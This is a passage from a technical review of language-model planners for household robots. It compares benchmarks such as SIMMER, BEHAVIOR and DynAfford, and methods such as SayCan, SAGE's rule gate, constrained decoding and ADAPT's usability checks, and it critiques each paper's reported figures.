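The size of the gain is uncertain. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort with the plain prompt and at high effort with the foresight prompt, so some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning. The paper does not specify the effort level for the version with safety checks alone, but if it was also high, extra reasoning by itself did little to reduce blocked actions. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, with its significance test giving an average reduction of 0.90 blocked actions per plan and its main table implying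 1.28. For latent failures, the prompt names several of the hazards that the executor later checks for, including unwashed hands and shared cutting boards. A fairer test would use a kitchen with a hazard that the prompt does not name.

The foresight prompt helped other models less consistently. The share of plans with a blocked action fell from 85% to 35% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 96% to 62% for DeepSeek, but stayed at 99% for Llama and Qwen. It rose from 66% to 75% for Gemini 3 Flash, although the number of blocked actions per plan nearly halved. Even with the prompt, 38% of GPT-5.4's plans contained a blocked action, so an open-loop planner built this way is still likely to stop partway through many plans.

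### Why feedback leaves latent failures in place

ReAct nearly eliminated blocked actions, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan, and only 10% of its runs were free of failures, a smaller share than with the plain prompt. The executor returns an error as soon as an action breaks a precondition, which lets the model correct it, but returns none for a latent failure such as raw chicken touching the cutting board. Lu and colleagues add that the extra actions an agent takes while recovering give it more chances to contaminate something or leave something on.

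A planner can therefore have few refused actions and still leave the kitchen unsafe. The obvious next step would be to combine feedback with the safety checks, since each reduces the failures that the other misses, but the researchers did not test this. They found that ReAct used about 25 times as many model calls as the foresight prompt.

Two other methods failed. LLM+P has a language model translate the task into PDDL, then passes the result to a classical planner, a program that searches for a valid sequence of actions. LLM+P produced no plan for any of the 100 tasks. RAP has the model search over outcomes it predicts itself, and its plans were only two or three steps long.

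### The same errors in the Embodied Agent Interface

SIMMER's categories describe what the model failed to account for. In the Embodied Agent Interface, Li and colleagues classify failures by what is wrong with the sequence of actions: a missing step, an additional step, a wrong order or a misused object. They count an unknown object or action separately, as a hallucination. The same mistake can therefore have quite different names in the two benchmarks.

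| Mistake | SIMMER | Embodied Agent Interface |
|---|---|---|
| grabbing an egg while holding a bowl | embodiment grounding deficiency | missing step (put down the bowl) |
| opening an open fridge | state tracking error | additional step |
| pouring a solid | affordance violation | affordance error |
| using an object the kitchen lacks | object hallucination | hallucination |

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested language models on VirtualHome and on BEHAVIOR, a simulator whose tasks are longer, averaging 14.6 steps. They report overall error rates of 19.5% for missing steps, such as not having a seated agent stand up first, and 14.2% for additional steps. The leading models added steps more often than they missed them when dividing VirtualHome tasks into subgoals, but missing steps were their most common error when writing action sequences for BEHAVIOR. GPT-4o left out a necessary step in 36%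 of its BEHAVIOR plans, put steps in the wrong order in 9%, and invented something in 1%. With o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, missing steps fell to 6% and 91% of plans ran to the end.

Results for later models do not show steady progress. *ReCAPA* reports that 75% of Claude 4 Sonnet's plans ran in BEHAVIOR and 68% completed the task, which is worse than o1-preview. In *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on new tasks without any special preparation. Its plans ran in 80.0% of BEHAVIOR tasks and 81.9% of VirtualHome tasks, but completed 72.0% and 67.6% respectively. These models are also well behind the best ones now.

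The winning team in that challenge reached 99.0% executable plans in BEHAVIOR and 94.3% in VirtualHome. It had a stronger model write answers, ran them through the benchmark's evaluator, and returned the error log to the model for correction up to eight times. The team then trained smaller models on the corrected answers. For BEHAVIOR, a model with 0.6 billion parameters was enough. The runners-up turned error logs into written rules, such as a rule that the model must open anything closed before using it.

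Bao and colleagues conclude that strong models fail because of a "human-simulator mismatch" rather than a lack of general knowledge. The tiny model's success supports this, since it can hardly have more knowledge of kitchens than Gemini. Its success may also show that the evaluator's rules are few and regular enough to memorize almost completely. If so, 99% executability in BEHAVIOR would be weak evidence that its plans would execute in a kitchen with different rules.

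### Frontier models on formal planning problems

Results on formal planning problems look very different. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave language models 360 newly generated problems in PDDL, from stacking blocks to scheduling an elevator. Each prompt contained the starting state, the action rules and the goal. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a separate program checked whether every action was applicable and whether the plan reached the goal.

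| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, a standard classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Several of the valid plans exceeded 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem, which it could not have done if it lost track of the state every fifteen actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro relied little on familiar words, since it solved nearly as many problems when random strings replaced them. It recognised the underlying puzzle from its structure alone in four of the eight problem types, which may have helped, but across the other four it solved only seven fewer problems in total than it did with familiar words.

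A formal description of the state probably doesn't explain why language models respect preconditions more often on the PDDL problems than in SIMMER, because SIMMER's prompt also lists every object's state and every action's rules. The amount of reasoning is a more likely explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on one of the problems with random names, while GPT-5.4 ran at low effort in SIMMER's plain-prompt condition. The goals may also matter, since a PDDL goal is an explicit list of facts, whereas a SIMMER task describes a dish and the model has to infer what must be true at the end.

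The formal problems may also suit language models better because many repeat a few actions. Corrêa and colleagues report that the models did especially well on repetitive problems. On Rovers, where several vehicles must travel, collect samples, take pictures and send data, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems, while LAMA solved 34. Cooking mixes many kinds of action, so it may be more like Rovers than like an elevator problem.

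Together, the experiments suggest that strong models can track preconditions over long plans, but do so reliably only when the prompt tells them to or they have a large enough reasoning budget. A direct test would run one model on SIMMER with the same prompt at several levels of reasoning effort. Builders who can write the full state and goal in PDDL can instead use a classical planner, which typically solves these problems within seconds on a single processor core and does not produce plans with blocked actions.

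### Newer models

A planner in a home doesn't start with a complete list of facts. *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested 15 models in a symbolic environment that hides whatever is in a closed drawer or another room. The models worked in a closed loop, with up to 100 steps for tasks that need about 22. The leading models' scores on the tabletop tasks are below, with GPT-5.4 for comparison.

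| Model | Executable actions | Unnecessary repeated actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.4% | 12.2% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 13.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 24.4% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6% | 47.7% | 23.1% |

In indoor tasks, 99.4% of GPT-5.5's actions were executable, and it completed 82.5% of the tasks. Executability is now high among the best models, and it no longer separates good planners from poor ones. GPT-5.4 chose executable actions more often than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed less than half as many tasks. GPT-5.4 kept repeating actions it had already tried and ran out of steps in 52.6% of the tabletop runs.

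The test set-up may explain part of the repetition. The agent saw only its 16 most recent actions, and facts about an object disappeared from its input once the object was out of view. A planner with a written record of what it had found might have repeated itself less.

Models do much worse when they have to work out preconditions from video. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*, built multiple-choice questions about preconditions from first-person recordings of people at work. GPT-6 Astra, a far newer model than GPT-5.4, answered 46.3% correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 39.7%. These scores don't show how often models would fail in a kitchen, because the researchers chose hard cases and an open model with 8 billion parameters scored 38.7%, one point below GPT-5.6 Sol. They do suggest that models that can reason well about written preconditions still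 have difficulty seeing whether a precondition holds.

Latent failures also persist in newer models. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra directly controlled robots and simulated agents. The model could often notice a failed action and try another approach, but had trouble verifying that a step had physically succeeded. In a prototype benchmark built around everyday needs, it concentrated on the current step and could lose track of the effects of earlier ones, such as a refrigerator it had left open. The paper gives no rate for such lapses.

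## Checking an action before it is executed

An agent can learn that the fridge is shut by reaching for the milk and reading the error message, but to catch the mistake before acting, it needs some knowledge of what will work. SayCan uses a trained estimate of whether a skill will succeed from the robot's current state. SAGE's gate uses written rules and a record of what the plan has done so far. The constrained decoding of Albinhassan and colleagues needs a full set of rules, the state of every relevant object, and a goal written as a formula. Checks that use more information can look further ahead, but more of that information can be wrong about the home.

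### SayCan's estimate for the next skill

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan for a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot has a library of skills such as "pick up the sponge" and "go to the table". Each skill has a controller, a short English label and an affordance function, which estimates the probability that the skill will succeed if the robot tries it now. SayCan chooses each step in the same way:

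1. The language model reads the instruction and the steps so far, and gives each label a probability of being the right next step.
2. The affordance functions give each skill a probability of succeeding from the current state.
3. SayCan multiplies the two numbers, and the robot executes the skill with the highest product.
4. SayCan adds that skill's label to the prompt and starts again, until "done" scores highest.

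With $i$ the instruction, $s$ the current state, $\ell_\pi$ the label of skill $\pi$ and $c_\pi$ the event that the skill succeeds, the choice is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i).$$

Suppose the robot has to fetch the milk and is standing in front of the closed fridge. In this invented example, the language model might score "take milk" at 0.6 and "open fridge" at 0.3. The affordance functions, using an image that shows no milk, might score them at 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.03 for taking the milk and 0.27 for opening the fridge, so the robot opens the fridge.

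Ahn and colleagues obtained the estimates by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when a skill succeeded and 0 when it did not, so the value learned for a state is the probability of success from that state. They used a learned estimate only for picking things up. For walking, they calculated the estimate from distance on a scale that runs to 100 metres, so every spot in one kitchen probably scores about the same. They set the estimate for putting things down to 1.0 in every state, because the language model already ordered placing after picking.

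They later added drawer skills, and the rule was that a robot standing next to the drawer could perform all of them. "Take the object out of the drawer" therefore scored as possible even when the drawer was shut. The drawer is the closest thing in these experiments to the fridge door, and only the language model kept its steps in the right order. The plans for drawer tasks were always correct, but the robot completed only 33% of the tasks, mostly because it failed to open the drawer wide enough or close it fully.

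### What the estimate added

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a copy of the kitchen. Three people judged whether the chosen skills were right for each instruction, and a plan counted as correct if at least two of them said it was.

| Instructions | Number | SayCan | Language model's score alone | Free text matched to the nearest skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% |
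| Same request from different starting states | 11 | 64% | 18% | 36% |
| Requests needing many steps | 15 | 73% | 67% | 60% |

SayCan's estimate of whether an action would succeed helped most when the right plan depended on the state. For example, when asked to put the coke on the counter, the robot was sometimes already holding the can. SayCan planned seven of the eleven tasks of this kind correctly, compared with two when using the language model's score alone. The sample is small, but the gain is where one would expect it. The estimate made little difference on long requests, because most failures came from the language model stopping early, for example after bringing one object of two. According to the paper's introduction, grounding nearly doubles performance, but over all 101 instructions it halved the error rate, from 33% to 16%.

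The robot carried out 74% of the tasks in the copy of the kitchen and 60% in the real one, where 81% of its plans were correct. Part of the gap between correct plans and completed tasks comes from skills that fail despite a high estimate, which Ahn and colleagues list as a limitation. For picking, the estimate was also for a controller trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, but a different controller, trained to imitate human demonstrations, moved the arm.

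### Why SayCan judges only one step

SayCan's affordance function takes the current state as its input. SayCan has no model to predict how the kitchen will look after the next skill, so it can choose a skill that works now but makes a later one impossible. For example, Ahn and colleagues' one-armed robot has to take the chips out of the drawer, put them on the counter, close the drawer and pick the chips up again. It has to put the chips down to free its arm for closing the drawer, but the affordance estimate for the current step doesn't account for that later skill.

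SayCan also has no complete plan before the robot starts to move, so nobody can check beforehand where the plan would end. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) describes both problems and illustrates the first problem with a robot that has to pull a block within reach with a hook, then pick up the block. Many grips that work for the skill "pick up the hook" don't let the robot pull the block close enough.

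Text2Motion replaces the single estimate with a product over the whole plan. A learned model predicts the state after each skill, and the planner chooses the grips and positions that maximise

$$\prod_{t=1}^{H} Q(s_t, a_t),$$

where $Q$ estimates the chance that step $t$ succeeds from the predicted state $s_t$ with movement parameters $a_t$. On a set of tabletop tasks it succeeded 82% of the time, against 13% for earlier language-based planners. Lin and colleagues chose tasks in which one skill's geometry affects the next, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary fetching. Their planner also has to know the position of each relevant object at the start. *SayCanPay* (2023) describes a cheaper extension, which adds a learned estimate of how much each action will pay off later and keeps several partial plans in play.

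The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that SayCan can't handle a task that needs a skill missing from its library. Ranking every skill at every step also takes a lot of computation. In *LLM-Planner* (2022), a version of SayCan adapted to ALFRED called the language model 22 times per task, compared with 7 for LLM-Planner.

SayCan scores from household simulators are often obtained without its learned estimate of which skills are feasible. *Semantic Skill Grounding for Embodied Instruction-Following in Cross-Domain Environments* (2024) tests SayCan in VirtualHome with the simulator's own object data in place of the value function, because training low-level controllers there is hard. *SAGE* uses its own rule checker as SayCan's filter. Such scores measure how well a language model chooses among skills that a separate check has already identified as feasible.

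### SAGE's gate

SAGE's gate simulates a whole plan with about 250 lines of Python, without calling a language model. Its state has five fields: *arrived* (where the agent has gone), *found*, *holding*, *opened* and *on*. Each action must satisfy a rule about these fields before it changes them.

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Pick an object | *found* is not empty and *holding* is empty |
| Place at a location | *holding* is not empty and *arrived* is that location |
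| Open, Close, TurnOn, TurnOff | *found* is the object in question |
| PutIn a container | the container is in *opened* |

In the plan "MoveTo fridge, Pick milk, Place table", the first step sets *arrived* to the fridge. At the second step *found* is still empty, so the gate stops and returns the step number, the action and the reason, NoFindBeforePick. The language model gets this reason in its prompt, rewrites that part of the plan and adds "Find milk". The gate then stops at "Place table", because the agent is holding the milk but is still at the fridge, and returns PlaceWrongLocation. Once the model adds "MoveTo table", the plan passes. The gate stops at the first violation, so each round finds only one mistake, but the named reason is still more useful than ALFWorld's "Nothing happens".

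The gate checks a plan mainly against the plan's own earlier steps. In the published algorithm, all five fields start empty, and the only information from the room is a list of visible objects. A fridge that is already open therefore counts as closed until the plan opens it, and no field records whether somebody else is using the microwave. The Pick rule in the table also doesn't cover closed containers. The full program presumably has a rule for them, since the paper's opening figure shows the gate stopping a robot from picking a potato out of a closed fridge.

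People can write the rules for when an action can be executed by hand, or a program can recover most of them from logs of which actions succeeded in which states. Such a program recovered 14 of 16 rules in AI2-THOR's standard rooms and 13 in computer-generated houses.

### What the gate changed

The researchers placed the gate between several planners and the AI2-THOR simulator and tested it on 38 tasks with four language models. The gate blocked 206 actions that broke a rule, and the affected part of the plan was rewritten before the agent acted. The researchers compared how many of each plan's steps the simulator accepted with the gate on and off.

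| Planner | Change in share of steps accepted | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot plan with no checks | +0.107 | yes |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the plan | +0.081 | no |
| Task split into sub-goals | +0.041 | no |
| SAGE, which already checks its plans | +0.016 | no |

The simulator accepts or rejects steps independently of the gate's rules, so the gain for the unguarded planner is evidence that the gate removes bad steps. The paper does not report how many of the 206 blocked actions would have worked anyway. A higher share of accepted steps also doesn't mean more tasks were finished.

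The gate addresses a fairly small part of the problem. In a related comparison over five models, failures from broken preconditions fell from 4.5% with the one-shot planner to 0.27% with SAGE, yet the simulator still rejected 29% of SAGE's steps. The researchers identify mismatched object names as the main remaining cause. For example, a plan that asks for a "cup" in a room that has only a "mug" can satisfy every rule about finding and holding objects and still fail.

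They also tested the gate on 305 VirtualHome tasks from the Embodied Agent Interface, which scores plans with its own rules. Redundant steps fell by 2.7 to 7.4 percentage points for every model. Executability rose by 3.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 3.6 points for one with 7 billion, but fell by 1.5 points for one with 14 billion. The share of plans that reached the goal did not change for any model.

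On this evidence, such a gate probably won't help a strong model much on short tasks. All of these models are weak by current standards, and the gain had already disappeared at 14 billion parameters. The gate may help more on long plans, since GPT-5.4 broke preconditions in most of SIMMER's recipes, but the researchers didn't test it on a model that strong. In any case, the gate takes only 0.008 milliseconds per plan to run.

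### A check that supplies the missing step

SAGE's gate returns the violation to the language model, while the symbolic planner in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* searches for actions that fix it. When the language model proposes "take milk from fridge", the planner looks for a sequence of actions that would make all the preconditions true. If they are already true, the sequence is empty and the agent takes the milk. If the fridge is closed, the sequence is "open fridge", and the agent opens the fridge before taking the milk.

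The researchers added this check to ReAct, the closed-loop method in which a language model reasons before each action. In a third version, a symbolic planner also tries to solve the whole task at every step.

| Tasks | Model | ReAct | With the check | With the check and the whole-task planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (134) | GPT-4o | 61.9% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| ALFWorld (134) | GPT-4o-mini | 35.1% | 81.3% | 99.3% |
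| Harder AI2-THOR tasks (16) | GPT-4o | 31.2% | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| Harder AI2-THOR tasks (16) | GPT-4o-mini | 6.2% | 68.8% | 62.5% |

With the check in place, 23% to 37% of the actions the models proposed were invalid, and the check repaired 53% to 80% of the invalid ones. On the harder tasks, one success adds six points, so the drop in the last row reflects one fewer success.

Task success rose sharply here, whereas SAGE's gate did not change goal correctness. This is most likely because these agents usually had the right goal but lost time on refused actions, and ALFWorld does not explain why it refuses an action. With the check, each refused action led to progress instead. In simulation, the check could also read the exact state of the room, which a robot could not do. On a four-legged robot with cameras, ReAct completed five of ten tasks on its own, seven with the check and all ten with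 the whole-task planner.

### Constrained decoding: removing the wrong action as the model writes

Albinhassan and colleagues apply the rules even earlier, while the language model is generating the action. Their program sets the probability to zero for any token that could not lead to an executable action.

Let $s$ be the current symbolic state, $u$ the part of the action that the model has written so far, and $\mathcal{L}(s)$ the list of all actions executable in $s$, spelled out as text. The model may write token $v$ next only if $v$ belongs to

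$$\mathcal{C}(s,u) = \{\, v \in \mathcal{V} \mid u \cdot v \in \mathrm{Prefix}(\mathcal{L}(s)) \,\},$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of all the model's tokens, $u \cdot v$ is the text with $v$ added, and $\mathrm{Prefix}$ collects every beginning of every action on the list. The program rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to one, which preserves the model's preferences among them.

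If the agent is at the closed fridge and the list contains "open fridge", "walk table" and "walk counter", the model can start with "open" or "walk". It can't start with "grab", even if "grab milk" is likely text, and after "open" it can only write "fridge". When the action is complete, the program marks the fridge as open in the state and rebuilds the list, which now includes "grab milk". Unlike Huang and colleagues' fixed list of steps, this one changes with the state, so an action that is legal at one step may not be legal later.

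Every plan written this way is executable according to the rules. The first action comes from the list for the starting state. The rules then give the state that follows, and the next action comes from the list for that state, and so on until the plan ends.

### Searching among the executable plans

The constraint keeps the model from writing an impossible action, but it doesn't steer the plan toward the goal. An agent that walks to the table, back to the fridge and to the table again obeys every rule. Albinhassan and colleagues therefore add Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of partial plans and spends more effort on the promising branches. At each point it favours tokens that have led to good plans so far, plus tokens that the language model considers likely and the search has rarely tried. It scores a complete plan $\pi$ that ends in state $s_\pi$ by

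$$V(\pi) = \begin{cases} R_G & \text{if } s_\pi \text{ satisfies the goal } G,\\ -h(s_\pi, G) - \lambda\,|\pi| & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_G$ is a fixed reward, $h$ is a standard planning estimate of how far the state is from the goal, and $\lambda|\pi|$ is a small penalty for length. The search stops when it finds a plan that reaches the goal, or after 250 seconds.

To separate the effects of the constraint and the search, the researchers switched them on and off across several planning methods. All the methods were given the same starting state, which the agent had gathered by exploring. The models were Qwen3.5 versions with 27 billion and 4 billion parameters.

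| Planning method | VirtualHome, 27B | ALFWorld, 27B | ALFWorld, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 61.0% | 15.4% | 2.4% |
| Neither, with extended reasoning | 59.0% | 16.9% | 5.6% |
| Constraint only | 98.5% | 32.3% | 24.0% |
| Search only | 99.0% | 29.2% | 4.8% |
| Constraint and search | 99.0% | 95.5% | 90.3% |

In VirtualHome, either search or the constraint was enough for the larger model, since no successful plan was longer than eight actions. ALFWorld plans ran to 30 actions and needed both, because search alone spent time on plans that could not run, while the constraint alone let the model take executable actions that didn't reach the goal. Extended reasoning barely helped the Qwen models, although Gemini 3.1 Pro solved long formal problems by reasoning alone. The Qwen models are much smaller, which may fully explain the difference.

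The ALFWorld percentages for the 27B model seem to be calculated from two different task totals. The figures 15.4%, 29.2% and 32.3% match 20, 38 and 42 tasks out of 130, but no whole number out of 134, while 95.5% is 128 out of 134. The researchers may have dropped four tasks in which exploration produced no usable state. If so, the combined method's lead is slightly larger than the table shows.

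### Comparison with direct policies

A direct policy receives the current camera image, outputs one action, and gets feedback on whether it worked before continuing. It has the same number of steps as the constrained agent but gets more feedback, because the constrained agent receives none while executing its final plan.

| Agent | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration, constraint and search, Qwen3.5-27B | 99.0% | 95.5% |
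| Exploration, constraint and search, Qwen3.5-4B | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Direct policy, Gemini-3-Flash | 91.0% | 50.8% |
| Direct policy, Qwen3.5-27B | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Direct policy, Qwen3.5-4B | 5.5% | 1.5% |

A model with 4 billion parameters beat Gemini-3-Flash by 40 points in ALFWorld, but the two did not differ significantly in VirtualHome. In three more runs with more reasoning, Gemini averaged 87.2% and 55.0%.

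The comparison favours the constrained agent in one respect, because it receives the simulator's rules and a formal goal, while a direct policy has to work out the rules from a list of actions and the results of its attempts. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether a builder should write the rules down, but it doesn't measure well how Gemini plans. Albinhassan and colleagues also tested no model stronger than Gemini-3-Flash, which is well behind today's best models.

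### What the guarantee depends on

The symbolic model's guarantee holds in the home only if the action rules are correct and the agent has recognised the right objects. For instance, the rules must account for whether a microwave is free, and judging that from images is a separate problem.

During exploration, the vision-language model proposes facts, and a program accepts that an object is in or on something only after the object has been seen from several viewpoints or successfully interacted with, such as by picking it up and putting it back. This filters out many false sightings, but it cannot add an object that the model never detects. In one failure, a fork blended into the tabletop, so it was missing from the state the planner used. Averaged over the three model sizes, failures at this stage caused 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks to fail. Only 1.0% of ALFWorld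 tasks failed after the agent had a usable state.

The search also needs the goal as a symbolic formula so that it can score plans. Albinhassan and colleagues used a fixed program to convert the benchmark's own annotation into this formula, but a person in a kitchen provides a sentence. Lin and colleagues have the language model translate the sentence into conditions that a program can check, and the whole-task planner in the hybrid system above also starts from a goal that the language model writes. With those goals, the planner found a complete plan at some point in 94% to 97% of the ALFWorld runs, but in only 0.4% to 1.6% of cases on the harder AI2-THOR tasks. One of these harder tasks was "Cook an egg", for a robot that has no cooking action. The paper doesn't show how often the translated goal was wrong and how often the written rules were too incomplete to reach it.

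### When an executable plan misses the goal

Every step of a plan must be executable, but whether the plan reaches its goal depends only on the final state. *SLoSa* (2026), a paper on small language models as robot planners, describes a verifier that checks a plan first for broken preconditions, then for broken safety rules. If the plan passes both checks but ends in the wrong state, the verifier labels it a goal failure. The safety rules apply to the whole run, so a rule against cutting salad on a board that has touched raw chicken could catch one of SIMMER's latent failures before the cooking starts.

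In an example from Lin and colleagues, the instruction is to move all the dishes from the table to the sink, and there are two dishes. A plan that moves only one reads well and is very likely to succeed at every step, so both of its SayCan scores would be high, even though it leaves the other dish on the table.

Albinhassan and colleagues' results show how common executable plans that miss the goal can be. With the constraint alone, every plan was executable under the rules, yet Qwen3.5-27B solved only about 42 ALFWorld tasks. With search added, it solved 128 from the same starting states. At least 86 of the constrained plans, roughly two thirds, were therefore executable but missed a goal that the model reached with search. The direct policies showed a similar pattern as they grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters. The share of ALFWorld tasks that ended in repeated unexecutable actions fell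 from 64.9% to 14.9%, but the larger model still ended 58.2% of tasks without reaching the goal.

A checker can also give credit for an action that could not be executed. The checker in *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026), like SIMMER's executor, continues after an unmet precondition, so a plan that never opens a basket can still get partial credit for putting a candle in it. Goal scores from such checkers should be reported with an executability score.

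Goals are also harder to check than preconditions, which may be why papers report executability so often. SAGE reports that one automatic goal checker gave the paper's own reference plans a score of 8%. Two people rated 72 runs instead, without knowing which planner had produced each one. They judged that SAGE completed 53% of its tasks and the one-shot planner 40%.

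## When an object is temporarily unusable: the DynAfford benchmark and ADAPT

SAGE's gate catches a plan that never opens the fridge, but its rules do not cover whether someone else is using the microwave. In April 2026 Chen and colleagues released DynAfford, a benchmark built around such conditions. In its harder tasks, an object the agent needs starts out occupied, used or dirty, and the instruction does not mention it. They also built ADAPT, a module that inspects the object through the agent's camera before the agent acts on it.

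### How DynAfford makes objects unusable

Chen and colleagues adapted the program that generates ALFRED's demonstrations, so the tasks are still jobs such as heating, washing and stacking things in AI2-THOR's kitchens and bathrooms. In static tasks, every object is usable from the start, as in ALFRED. Dynamic tasks keep the same instructions but change the starting state. The microwave may already be running and become free only after a while, a pan or plate may be stained from earlier use, or a cloth may be dirty. The researchers added facts such as "isClean" to ALFRED's PDDL rules, used a classical planner to generate new demonstrations with the extra steps, and kept only the tasks the planner could still solve.

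DynAfford's headline size of 2,628 demonstrations and 10,106 instructions covers only the training set. The test set has 451 demonstrations and 2,076 instructions, so four or five instructions typically describe the same job in the same room.

| Test instructions involving | Familiar rooms, static | Familiar rooms, dynamic | Unfamiliar rooms, static | Unfamiliar rooms, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
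| an appliance | 86 | 128 | 249 | 157 |
| tableware | 82 | 605 | 204 | 316 |
| cloth | 46 | 106 | 49 | 0 |
| an appliance and another object | 0 | 28 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 214 | 867 | 502 | 493 |

There are only four unfamiliar test rooms. None of their dynamic tasks involves a cloth, although the paper's leading example is a dirty cloth that should be washed before it goes into a drawer.

Chen and colleagues use "affordance" for two different problems. An occupied microwave will not open, which is an execution-time failure. A dirty plate apparently blocks no action. In the one goal specification they print, for a stacking task, cleanliness is part of the goal and not a precondition of any action. An agent can therefore use the dirty plate without an error message and fail the task at the end, which is a latent failure. Simulator feedback can reveal the microwave's state but not the plate's,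 just as error messages in SIMMER did not help with raw chicken on the cutting board.

### How much success dropped

CAPEAM, from 2023, and FILM, from 2021, are agents trained for ALFRED, with separate parts for planning, seeing and moving. Both lost almost all of their successes on dynamic tasks. These are the scores in unfamiliar rooms, without ADAPT:

| Agent | Success, static | Success, dynamic | Goal conditions, static | Goal conditions, dynamic |
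|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPEAM | 37.05% | 1.41% | 58.84% | 18.28% |
| FILM | 16.73% | 1.82% | 42.02% | 12.35% |
| LLM-Planner | 4.77% | 0.00% | 28.33% | 4.47% |
| SayCan | 0.00% | 0.00% | 21.90% | 0.96% |

Chen and colleagues also gave CAPEAM the correct subgoals and expert trajectories, which the other agents did not get, so that its failures would come from misjudging objects rather than from bad plans.

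LLM-Planner and SayCan, the two agents that plan with a language model, started with success rates too low to fall much. LLM-Planner went from 24 successes in 502 to none in 493, and SayCan had none to begin with. Their success rates therefore can't show that unusable objects are a special problem for language-model planners. LLM-Planner's goal-condition score is better evidence because it started high enough to fall substantially, from 28% to 4%.

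Even CAPEAM's drop has more than one possible cause. Chen and colleagues write that the goals and success criteria are identical in the two halves, so only reasoning about affordances explains the difference. But the printed goal adds a condition about cleanliness, which contradicts this. The scores also suggest that dynamic tasks have more conditions to meet. CAPEAM's goal-condition score over all unfamiliar rooms is 36.28%. If that figure pools every condition, 44% of the 3,382 conditions must belong to static tasks, which is about 3.0 conditions per static instruction and 3.8 per dynamic one. FILM's scores give the same split.

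Some of the extra conditions probably come from a different mix of tasks, since tableware appears in 64% of the dynamic instructions in unfamiliar rooms but 41% of the static ones. The drop from 37% to 1% is probably too large for the task mix to explain fully, but its exact size means little. A cleaner experiment would run each task twice, once with the microwave free and once with it in use.

### How ADAPT handles one action

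ADAPT sits between an agent's planner and its low-level controller. In STRIPS terms, it adds one precondition, usable($x$), to actions on kinds of object that can become unusable, and it reads the truth of that precondition from an image. It works as follows:

1. The planner proposes a high-level action, such as opening the microwave. If the target is not a kind of object that ADAPT monitors, the agent simply goes ahead.
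2. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, answers whether the object is in view.
3. A fine-tuned copy of LLaVA receives three pictures side by side: a usable object of that kind, an unusable one, and the agent's current view. It answers whether the object in the current view is usable.
4. If the answer is no, ADAPT stores the proposed action instead of executing it.
5. A language model receives the object, its condition and a list of 17 possible actions, and chooses one that deals with the problem. For an occupied microwave this should be "Wait", and for a dirty plate "CleanObject". Before cleaning, the agent puts down whatever it is carrying.
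6. During a wait, ADAPT repeats the check at intervals. Once the object is usable, the agent executes the stored action and carries on with the original plan.

Chen and colleagues describe step 5 as common-sense inference, but their prompts give the model most of the answer. For tableware and cloths, the model reads that the object is dirty and must choose an action that would clean it from a list that includes "CleanObject". For appliances, it reads that the object is occupied for now, and the list includes "Wait". A lookup table that matched the first group to cleaning and the second to waiting would probably make the same choices. Choosing between the two actions would test common-sense inference if the model had to work out the problem itself, for instance when a pan is both dirty and on a lit stove.

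Step 3 is the hard one. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They took the training images from replayed demonstrations and needed only one pass through them on a single graphics card. For microwaves, they prompt the model to look only at the light inside, where dark means available and yellow means occupied. This rule suits the simulator, but a real microwave can be dark with food still in it.

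### Judging usability from an image

The fine-tuned model judged usability correctly 75.39% of the time across all object types, including 95.62% on microwaves and 90.40% on pans. Chen and colleagues suggest that large objects are easier because they fill more of the view, whereas the signs of use on a mug or cloth are subtle. The commercial models they tried, including GPT-4o, are all old now and scored more than ten points lower on average.

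ADAPT checks an occupied microwave repeatedly, so errors can accumulate even at 95.62% accuracy per judgement. If the errors were independent and equally common in both directions, ten checks in a row would all be right with probability $0.9562^{10}$, or about 64%, and otherwise the agent would try the door too early. Real errors are probably correlated, since the view hardly changes while the agent stands still, and an early attempt need not ruin the task, but accuracy measured on single images still overstates how reliable a long wait will be.

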